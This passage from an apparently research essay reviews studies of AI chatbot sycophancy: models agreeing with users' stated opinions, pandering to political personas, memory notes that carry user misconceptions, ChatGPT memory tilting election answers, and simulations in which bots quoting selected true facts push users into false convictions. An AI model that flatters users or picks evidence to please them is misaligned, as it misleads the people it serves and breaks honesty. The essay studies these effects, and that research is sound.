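Other experiments found that exchanging views reduced bias, even on political questions. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, showed Americans a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast its future extent. Some participants revised their answers alone, while others saw the average answer of their neighbours in a network with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals. In one version the screen also showed the two parties' logos, and in another participants could see their neighbours' political identities.

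According to *Can social media networks reduce political polarization* (2018), a University of Pennsylvania account of the study, 2,400 people took part. At first, nearly 40% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats read the graph as showing that sea ice was increasing. After the anonymous exchange, 88% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats read it correctly. People who got extra time to think but no exchange remained polarised. Showing party logos or identities reduced learning and kept the two parties polarised.

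These networks were mixed, so they don't show what happens in a circle that leans one way. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested this with two online experiments that grouped Democrats only with Democrats and Republicans only with Republicans. Members answered factual questions on which the parties tend to err in opposite directions, saw their peers' estimates and revised their own. The groups became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together even though neither party saw the other's estimates. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a like-minded circle always increases its members' bias.

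### What separates the cases

Paying people to be accurate does not seem to explain the difference, because Oprea and Yuksel paid for accuracy and still found amplification, as did the dot experiment. People who post on social media may also seek approval rather than accuracy. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, found that social media users sent less truthful messages when they were rewarded for being perceived as truthful. A neighbour who wants drivers to find her credible has a similar reason to tell them what they hope to hear.

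The form of the answers has a clearer effect. Suppose the lane will reduce trade by 5%, and three drivers predict falls of 5%, 15% and 25%. If they can say only whether trade will fall, all three say yes, and each learns only that the others agree. If they exchange numbers, the driver who guessed 25% learns that she is an outlier. Suppose she then moves halfway to the group's average of 15%, revising her guess to 20%. The driver who guessed 15% is already at the average, and the driver who guessed 5% has counted customers and keeps that estimate. The average falls from 15% to 13.3%, closer to the truth, even though no one guessed below the true figure.

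The average improved only because the best-informed driver held her ground. If all three had moved by the same fraction, it would have stayed at 15%. In Oprea and Yuksel's bottom-half pairs, the more accurate partner moved, so exchanging numbers made the pair less accurate. The outcome depends on whether people nearer the truth move less than people nearer the shared wish. They may do so when forecasting sea ice, since anyone who reads the graph carefully has a reason for confidence. People judging their own intelligence have little basis for confidence apart from what they wish were true.

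Knowing people's politics can change whom we listen to. In the experiments in *Epistemic spillovers*, participants learned other people's political views and saw how well those people sorted invented objects called "blaps", a task unrelated to politics. Participants preferred to hear from politically similar people and were more influenced by their answers, because they wrongly believed these people were better at the task. An answer that attributes opinions to "fellow drivers" might affect the resident similarly, whereas an anonymous list of estimates would give her less reason to sort people into sides.

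Exchanging views also helps most when people's errors are independent. Suppose every driver overestimates the fall in trade by 5 percentage points because of a shared wish, and each also makes a typical individual error of 15 points in either direction. One driver's guess will typically be wrong by about 16 points, the average of ten guesses by about 7, and the average of a hundred by just over 5. Averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared one, however many people contribute. A like-minded group can therefore become more accurate while keeping its whole bias, if its members' individual errors were large.

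Wishful thinking can also make people misjudge how independent their sources are. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants signals about their performance on an intelligence test, some of which were repeats from a single source. Participants generally underestimated how likely identical signals were to share a source, more so when the news was flattering. The resident may be slower to notice that five friends are repeating one shopkeeper if she likes what he wrote.

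### A skewed circle without biased friends

Premise 2 is that the user's circle shares her motivated bias. But even if nobody in the circle is biased, it can mislead her if it is an unrepresentative sample of opinion. Public estimates of support for climate policy offer a test of how much this can mislead people. In a survey of 6,119 Americans, the average guess was that 37% of the public supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but 67% did. Both Republicans and Democrats guessed too low.

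Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support*, asked whether people's choice of contacts could produce this underestimation. In their models, each person knows her contacts' opinions exactly and estimates public opinion by averaging those opinions and her own. She makes no motivated error, so any mistake comes from the network.

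Suppose two-thirds of people in a large network support a policy, and any two people have a 60% chance of being connected if they agree about it and a 30% chance if they disagree. A supporter then knows four fellow supporters for every opponent, so she estimates support at 80%. An opponent knows equal numbers of each and estimates it at 50%. Homophily thus explains why opponents guess too low, but it makes supporters guess too high. Supporters would see support as low as 50% only if they were half as likely to connect with a given fellow supporter as with a given opponent.

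Landgren and colleagues therefore conclude that homophily alone could explain the survey only if it were unrealistically lopsided, with opponents highly insular and supporters mixing mostly with opponents. Studies disagree about which side is more insular. Adding media that overrepresent critics of climate policy produces realistic errors even when both sides are equally insular, but evidence that the media do this is also mixed.

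They reached the same conclusion with a second model, in which newcomers connect to people who already have many contacts, as often happens online. Such uneven connections can also skew what people see. Suppose that 60 of 100 residents support the cycle lane, but everyone follows the same five local accounts and four of those oppose it. Anyone who judged by these accounts would put support at 20%. The friendship-paradox experiment showed that people often fail to correct for this unevenness even when they can see the whole network.

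A resident who is wrong about what other people think will also be wrong about the shops if she treats the popularity of a view as evidence for it. An assistant that summarises her circle accurately could still mislead her about both by reporting that "local people expect trade to fall". Saying "your friends" instead of "local people" would make the sentence true, though she might still draw the same conclusion.

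## Whether assistants lean toward the user's side when they know the user's context

Premise 3 is that the assistant's answer leans toward the views of the user's circle. But an answer that favours the resident's side could reflect an opinion she stated in the conversation, one the assistant inferred from her earlier chats (perhaps from questions about parking permits), or her friends' opinions. Most of her friends also drive, so all three would tilt the answer the same way, and one could not tell from the answer alone which was responsible. Nearly all the evidence concerns the user's own opinions, stated or inferred.

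### Opinions the user states

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2 for individual models. Some of this agreement may not be deference, since a chatbot may agree that climate change is a threat whoever is asking. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also several generations old.

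*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used another language model to play the users. It took on five political personas, from populist right to anti-establishment left, in three tones of voice, and discussed immigration, elections and vaccines. The personas argued for their views without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different confidence in the same facts depending on the persona. But the personas had instructions to keep arguing until they had convinced the chatbot or concluded that they never would. The result therefore shows how chatbots respond to a persistent opponent, whereas the resident only asks whether the lane will hurt the shops.

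*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, offers an economic model of one reason an assistant might lean toward the user's side even without pressure. The AI adviser in the model has more information than the user, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user seems to be. This gives it an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe. A user who expects the tilt can correct for it but still learns less, because the advice varies less with the facts. Like premise 1, the model is about what users wish were true, whereas the audits record their opinions or party. Nobody has checked how an assistant treats a driver who wants the lane to fail but doubts that it will.

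### ChatGPT with memory on and off

The most realistic test of inferred opinions used people's own ChatGPT accounts. In the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton University audited ChatGPT's answers to 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the first results.

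Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of questions through each participant's account. Some were about where the candidates stood on an issue, how tariffs had affected the country, or what had happened at a local rally. In others, the extension named a concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, including details that the user never asked it to keep.

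Two language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received the four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

The repeated answers matter because ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary even when the settings stay the same. If two such answers typically differed by half a point, an auditor who asked once with memory and once without would find a gap of about that size even if memory had no effect, and might attribute all of it to memory. The gap between two answers from the same setting gives a baseline to subtract. In the audit, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Chance alone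 would very rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.001).

This figure counts movement in any direction. On average, memory moved answers slightly toward the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average answer with memory is more favourable to the participant's party than about 54% of answers without memory.

An answer can also move toward the user by becoming more balanced. In one of the researchers' two published examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. In the other, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a 0 without memory and a −3 with it, in an answer that recommended the Democratic candidate. The published averages do not separate movement toward neutral from movement away from it, because the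 researchers measured the distance between answers, not each answer's distance from neutral. The averages therefore do not show that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant", as the researchers' summary says.

The judges found only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to voting-advice questions. Both came with memory on, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The resident would find this kind of lean hard to notice because she sees only her own version of the answer.

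Memory changed the slant of answers most on questions about news. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier noted that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news chatbots present. A question about a council's plan for a local street is more like a question about news than a request for voting advice.

The results are preliminary. The researchers released them early because of the election and warn that the numbers may change. They are preparing a fuller report with more experiments. The comparison may also miss some personalisation, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. An answer that mentions the user's job would show a judge that it had used memory, so the ratings may not have been fully blind. A judge's own political lean is less of a problem, because it would affect all four answers to a question in much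 the same way.

The audit cannot show which remembered information changed the answers, because switching memory off removes all of it at once. ChatGPT infers demographic facts about its users and also retains their opinions and preferences (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025). One participant may have told ChatGPT in September whom she supported, while another may only have asked for help with a nursing rota.

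### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would use one. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The team then gave these histories to several models and compared the answers with those the models gave without any history.

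To measure agreement sycophancy, the team took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the person had. Each story was rewritten to suit a student and ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human raters in 81.5% of a sample.

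Each model answered with the student's full conversations as context, and separately with a memory profile, a short description of the student based on those conversations. The last two columns of the table show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
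| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about three answers out of ten without a memory profile and in roughly three out of four with one. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the information in it. Two other results count against the explanation that the model flattered students because it knew them. When the team replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones about factual topics and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15 for Llama 4 Scout and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The team also measured how well two models understood the students' personalities, and better understanding did not go with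 more sycophancy.

Perspective sycophancy depended much more on the information the model had. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Students saw two answers side by side in random order, one written with their conversations as context and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their political views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average (+0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini).

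The models had also tried to describe each student's politics, and 45% of students rated Claude's description at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini's. The policy explanations matched the student's views more closely when the description was very accurate than when the model could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model thus seems to frame an answer from someone's side only when it has information about that person, such as that they are a driver or a Democrat.

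This may help explain why the average shift in the Princeton audit was so small. If ChatGPT could infer the politics of only some participants, a moderate lean toward those participants would look smaller in the average over all participants. With only 38 students, Jain and colleagues could easily have missed an average effect as small as the one in the Princeton audit.

Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs. They did not rate two answers written without context, so there is no way to know how often ordinary variation would have produced different ratings. The Princeton design avoids this problem. The team also had to build its own memory profiles, because companies do not give outside developers access to their products' memory features. Neither the agreement test nor the policy test involved a factual dispute like the one about the shops.

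### What memory systems keep and what they lose

A memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves some of them when the user asks something new, and inserts them into the model's prompt. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how this process affects answers to questions that have an agreed correct answer. Their benchmark, MIST, contains 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which people strongly agree. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two other models then acted out a short conversation in which a user voiced the misconception to an assistant.

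The models under test later faced the original question in one of three ways: with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Bensal and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly without context and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.2 gave these results:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
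|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the moral dilemmas fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was equally vulnerable. Its rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. Newer models are therefore not immune. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in the students' study, but that study used different questions and a different kind of memory, so the two results do not conflict.

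A user's mistaken note rarely changed a model's answers on chemistry it could reliably answer, but users' notes often changed its answers to moral questions. Neither set of questions tests a case like the effect of a cycle lane on a particular street, which has a factual answer that a model is unlikely to have in advance.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, because a note may record the user's belief but omit the assistant's objection to it. When the simulated assistant had criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas barely changed (42.1% compared with 43.7%). Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, dropped from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the change of mind came from the user and so was recorded in the notes.

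How the notes are presented also matters. On the moral dilemmas, replacing the notes with the full conversation, while keeping the instructions that introduce the content as memories, cut sycophancy from 31.2% to 21.4%. Keeping the notes but presenting them as ordinary chat history cut it about as much, to 20.0%. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions to personalise. But on the science questions, changing the content helped more than changing the presentation.

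Memory transmits correct beliefs as readily as incorrect ones. When the simulated user was right and the model was initially wrong, memory notes led the model to the correct answer in 72–87% of moral cases and 38–43% of scientific ones. The systems pass on whatever the user believes, so whether they help depends on whether the user is right. The dot players similarly passed on evidence and bias together.

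The problem has partial remedies. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the system recalled facts about users as well as before. A warning in the prompt that memories might be opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate only to 26.5%.

Retrieving memories about the user can also make assistants more sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-personalisation with 1,700 items covering sycophancy, irrelevant references to the user's life, and repetitive answers. Scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1% when models had a memory system. Fewer than a quarter of the items concern sycophancy, so these drops mostly reflect the other two faults, but scores on the sycophancy items fell too. When the user implied something false, GPT-4o-mini's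 score for resisting the error dropped from 81 to 44 out of 100 with the memory system Mem0.

Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even when they were irrelevant to the question. The models then gave a memory more than twice as much attention, relative to its length, as the user's question. Attention is a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The resident might ask a neutral question about trade figures and get an answer built around her parking because the system had a note about it. Elaborate systems that summarised the user or linked events together generally did worse than simple text retrieval. Filtering the memories afterwards gave only limited improvement and often reduced useful personalisation.

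### Opinions of the user's friends

None of these studies gave a model posts by a user's friends or a list of accounts the user follows. OP-Bench came closest, by accident, because it was built from long conversations between pairs of people. But Hu and colleagues recast one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant, so the second person's remarks became the assistant's own. Jain and colleagues mention a project by Jones and others that trained models on individuals' social media data, and many of its participants found the results creepy. That project did not test whether the models leaned toward the views of anyone's friends.

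The findings about users' own opinions may not apply to friends' posts. An assistant would receive the posts as source material, and even a faithful summary would carry their slant, so training a model to resist sycophancy would not remove that slant. In this respect, premise 3 may be easier to satisfy with friends' posts than with a stored profile. But an assistant that also searches the web could report the friends' complaints and then contradict them with trade figures.

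Models may also defer less to friends than to the user. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which models agreed more often with beliefs expressed in the first person than with beliefs attributed to someone else. An assistant might accept the resident's own claim that trade will fall, but describe the same claim from her friends as something "some neighbours expect". The memory benchmarks suggest an opposite risk, that the assistant loses evidence against the user's view. A system that reduced a long thread to the note "neighbours say the lane will hurt trade" could lose a shopkeeper's reply with sales figures, just as Mem0 lost the assistant's objections.

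An assistant can also infer things about the user from her friends' posts. Since drivers tend to befriend drivers, an assistant that reads ten complaints about parking could infer that the resident drives and frame its answer to please her. The comparison suggested earlier, which changes the posts but not her profile, would not distinguish this from passing on her friends' views. An auditor could separate the two by telling the assistant in every condition that the resident supports the lane, so that it could learn nothing more about her position from the posts. If the answers still became less favorable to the lane when her friends' posts did, the friends' opinions would be responsible. Labelling the same posts as strangers' in some conditions would then show whether the assistant gives friends special weight or leans toward any text it retrieves.

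## How one conversation differs from a network of people

Even if an audit showed that an assistant's answers follow the posts of a user's friends, the dot experiment would not be enough to predict how biased the user would become. The players in that experiment formed a chain of separate people, while the user consults one program repeatedly.

| | Network of dot players | Resident and her assistant |
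|---|---|---|
| Who holds the bias | Every player | The resident and her friends, and the assistant only if it favours answers that users like |
| What lies behind each report | Eight people's own look at the dots | Often the same posts, summarised again |
| What the reader sees of the sources | An exact count without names | A summary, sometimes with links |
| How often she consults the same source | Once per screen | As often as she asks |
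| Where her own view goes | On to the next wave | Back to the assistant, and to her friends if she posts it |

Some of these differences favour the assistant. In the network, each wave of players biased the tally towards what they wanted before passing it on, while an assistant that summarises posts has no personal stake in parking. Links to the posts could also let the resident check who wrote each complaint and discount those from drivers, which the players could not do.

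Other differences leave the resident worse off than the players. Each wave of players looked at the dots again, so a new tally contained some new evidence, whereas a tenth summary of the same posts contains none. A player's answer also influenced only later players, but the resident's remark that the lane will ruin the street may shape the next answer the assistant gives her. If she then repeats that answer in her neighbourhood group, the assistant may later retrieve her post as a further sign of local opinion.

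### One report counted five times

The values fitted to the dot experiment show how much repetition could matter. With a bias (β) of 0.27 in log-odds, the resident alone has a 56.7% chance of expecting trade to fall. Her assistant then reports that five of eight friends expect a fall. That is one more than an even split, so her log-odds rise by α (0.232) to 0.502, a probability of about 62%.

Over the next week she asks about the bakery, deliveries, Saturday trade and the council's survey. Each answer mentions local opinion, drawn from the same eight friends. If she treats all five reports as new evidence, her log-odds become 0.27 + 5 × 0.232 = 1.43, a probability of about 81%. If she recognises the repetition, she stays at 62%.

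The dot network also settled near 62%, but each player there added only one tally to her own view of a screen. The resident can count the same report repeatedly, and counting it ten times would take her to 93%. These constants come from people judging dots for one second, so they illustrate the logic but do not predict anyone's opinion of a cycle lane.

Even if she recognises the repetition, she still hasn't corrected for the wish her friends share. That wish alone would produce an average of 4.54 favourable answers out of eight, so five is only 0.46 above that average. Correcting for this would take her to about 59%.

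### Missing the overlap between sources

*Correlation neglect* is the error of treating reports as independent when they partly rest on the same source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. In one condition, three intermediaries each averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer and reported the result. Participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped.

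Suppose A's estimate is 160 and the other three are all 80. The best guess is their average, 100. But each intermediary reports 120, the average of 160 and 80. Someone who averages A's 160 with the three reports gets 130, because A's estimate enters the sum four times. Anyone who knows how the reports were made can recover the original 80 by doubling 120 and subtracting 160.

Many participants didn't correct for the overlap between reports. On a scale where 0 means removing the overlap completely and 1 means ignoring it, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68, compared with 0.05 among people who received uncorrelated reports. Raising the stakes lowered the median only to 0.65. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0.00, although individual answers still varied widely. People seem able to make the correction when they notice the need for it and the arithmetic is easy.

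Enke and Zimmermann found the same error with newspaper articles. They asked people to estimate Germany's economic growth in 2012 and gave some of them two articles reporting forecasts from different institutes, one of which partly depended on the other. The resident has a harder task than the participants in either experiment because she does not know how many of her friends' posts rest on one shopkeeper's letter. In the container task, A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, so double-counting made beliefs swing without pushing them consistently one way. But if the repeated source is a circle of people who share a wish, each extra count pushes beliefs toward that wish.

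Two recent theoretical papers apply this idea to AI advice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a user treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. This does no harm if the two do not overlap, but if they do, she counts the shared evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the correct weights. If the two sources are equally reliable and λ measures their overlap from 0 to 1, each source's log-odds should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ). Both sources count in full when there is no overlap, and their weights approach one half each as the overlap becomes complete, so that the same evidence counts only once.

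The second case resembles that of a resident who has read her friends' posts before the assistant summarises them. A general distrust of AI would not stop her from counting the posts more than once. If she always gave the assistant half weight and her own reading full weight, she would still count the posts one and a half times, and she would undervalue anything new the assistant found.

### Missing what the answer leaves out

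A source can also mislead without repeating anything, by passing on only evidence that fits the reader's view. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) examined how people respond when a source does this openly. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants estimated their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The source then showed every remaining number on the side the participant had guessed, adding others only if needed to bring the total shown to three.

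In one round, a participant who first saw 150 and guessed "above" was then shown 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the source would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing ones had to be 50, 70 or 90, with an expected value of 70. Including them lowers the average to 110, which happened to be the exact answer. The mean estimate was 119, compared with 110 in a control group that saw 70 on the screen in place of each missing number.

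All participants had passed a test on how the source worked, but many still averaged only the numbers they saw. Feedback on earlier rounds did not reduce this error. The error grew when the numbers were more awkward to average, although the missing evidence was no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder about the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. Enke concludes that the missing evidence often did not come to mind.

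An assistant could give such a reminder by saying, for example, that it found ten posts about the lane and quoted three. But the resident would also need to know how it chose the three. Enke's participants could infer that a missing number was low, but the resident could not otherwise tell whether a missing post was a rebuttal, a duplicate or an advertisement.

### A model of an assistant that pleases the user

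Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, combine this kind of selection with repeated conversation. Their simulated user has no wish about the answer and begins with 50% confidence in each of two possibilities. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
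2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each fact supports the true answer with a probability of 60%.
3. The bot makes a claim about one of them. An impartial reply states one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim most supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

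Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each probability of a sycophantic reply, π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer. Each claim shifts her log-odds by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so she reaches 99% once the claims for the false answer outnumber those for the true one by 12.

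Spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1. A bot that always echoes the user gives her no information about the world, so whichever opinion she voices early tends to become a conviction. A bot that made random false claims caused fewer spirals at every π above 0, because its errors did not depend on what she had just said.

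#### When the bot may state only truths

Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate, but the rate still rose with π because a sycophantic bot can offer the user a supporting fact more often than an impartial one. If she voices the false opinion, an impartial bot will give her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports that opinion, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she voices the true opinion, the sycophantic bot can support her 84% of the time.

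At 50% confidence, these effects cancel. She voices each opinion half the time, and 60% of the facts she hears support the truth, just as they would from an impartial bot. But if her confidence in the truth drops below about 29%, she voices the false opinion so often that most of the facts she hears support it. Starting from 50%, she falls below that level once she has heard three more facts for the false opinion than for the true one. An impartial bot would probably correct an early run of misleading facts, but here she can keep hearing mostly misleading facts even though every statement is true.

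The same selection could mislead the resident about her friends. In the earlier example, an exact report of their six-to-four split raised her confidence from 60% to 77%. If the assistant instead quotes only three of the six who expect a fall in trade, her confidence rises to about 84%, even though every quotation is genuine. It would rise just as far if her friends were evenly split, since the assistant could still find three who agree with her. Selective quotation can therefore strengthen her belief whenever some of her friends share it, even without a biased circle (premise 2).

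#### When the user knows that the bot may flatter

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the user could detect the flattery more easily, and the rate fell. When the bot could state only true facts, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot at π = 0.2 and above. Selected facts misled this informed user even more than invented ones, probably because the selection is harder to detect statistically.

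These results describe an ideal reasoner, and real people might do worse or lose interest. The resident is also unlikely to discuss a cycle lane for anywhere near a hundred rounds. The model is most useful for showing that warning users and banning false statements can both help without fully solving the problem, because neither changes how the assistant chooses what to report.

### Do people learn more bias from machines?

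*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared the two kinds of loop directly. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified sets as "sad" 65% of the time.

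The neural network exaggerated the lean in the human answers because those answers were noisy. When a learner cannot tell which answer is right, it scores best by always giving the more common one. When the network was trained on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. An assistant that reports a six-to-four split among friends as "local people expect trade to fall" leaves out the minority view in a similar way.

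New participants first judged faces alone and then alongside the network. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the network's answer, so a change in these first answers means they had learned its bias rather than just copying. The share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% to 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last block. Other participants saw answers from people who had learned from the original group's answers. Two more groups received a false description of their partner. The table gives each group's rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points.

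| | Told the partner was an AI | Told the partner was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers came from the AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Answers came from people | 2.5 | 0.9 (within the range of chance) |

Both the answers and the label mattered, but the label had a particularly strong effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. They changed their answer about 32% of the time when they believed the partner was an AI, whoever had produced the answers, but only 11% to 17% of the time when they believed it was a person. This may not hold for every kind of advice, since *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who heeded advice used it similarly whether it was labeled "AI" or "peers".

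The face task's finding that people did not amplify one another's bias seems to contradict the dot experiment, but the two designs differ. Participants in the face task had no reason to want sad faces. They saw one partner's answer at a time, after making their own judgement, whereas dot players saw eight answers in advance. The AI partner also answered "sad" 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the human partners. The face task therefore shows that a more biased and more consistent partner taught people more bias, but not that machines amplify bias more than people do.

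Later studies have tested related effects more often than this particular loop. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes increased stereotyping. Recommendations that went against stereotypes eliminated and effectively reversed it, though they had less influence than the matching ones. These results support the claim that slanted advice can enlarge an existing bias, but the experiments compared people's judgements with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who had human advisers.

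*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that AI advice is especially powerful. Participants decided how much real money to give to a malaria charity from a possible £97 lottery prize. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without advice. The AI affirmed users' intentions in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and users rated it more trustworthy and convincing. Despite this large difference in affirmation, donations did not differ detectably. They averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences that chance could explain. However, the evidence that AI advice had no effect compared with no advice was weak, and more than a third of those advised by a person did not believe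 their adviser was human.

### When the assistant moves toward the user

Maier and colleagues suggest this is because users steered the model's advice toward their own plans before it could influence them. When asked directly how much to donate, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

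In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured changes in both the participants' opinions and the chatbot's stated positions. They assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 disputed questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement against their own view. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue the opposite side. In one of these groups, the model also had each participant's demographic details, short self-description and stated opinions.

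On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by 0.75 points after reading the statement, 0.87 after the standard debate and 0.93 after the personalised one. Neither debate changed opinions significantly more than the statement did. The model's position moved by 1.19 points in the standard debates and 1.48 in the personalised ones, mostly toward the participant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the model's shift, but the extra 0.29 points could be due to chance, given the uncertainty in both figures. Participants noticed that the gap between their position and the model's had narrowed, but underestimated by how much.

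A chat assistant may come to agree with the resident because she kept pressing, whereas a friend might have been persuaded by her good argument. She could easily mistake the assistant's agreement for confirmation from an informed source. Under the overlap formula, the assistant's later answers deserve less and less weight as separate evidence because they contain more and more of her own opinion. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that people made this mistake within ten minutes. However, the conversations in their study started from disagreement, and an assistant that already leaned toward the user would have to shift less to agree.

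### Why an assistant might amplify less than friends do

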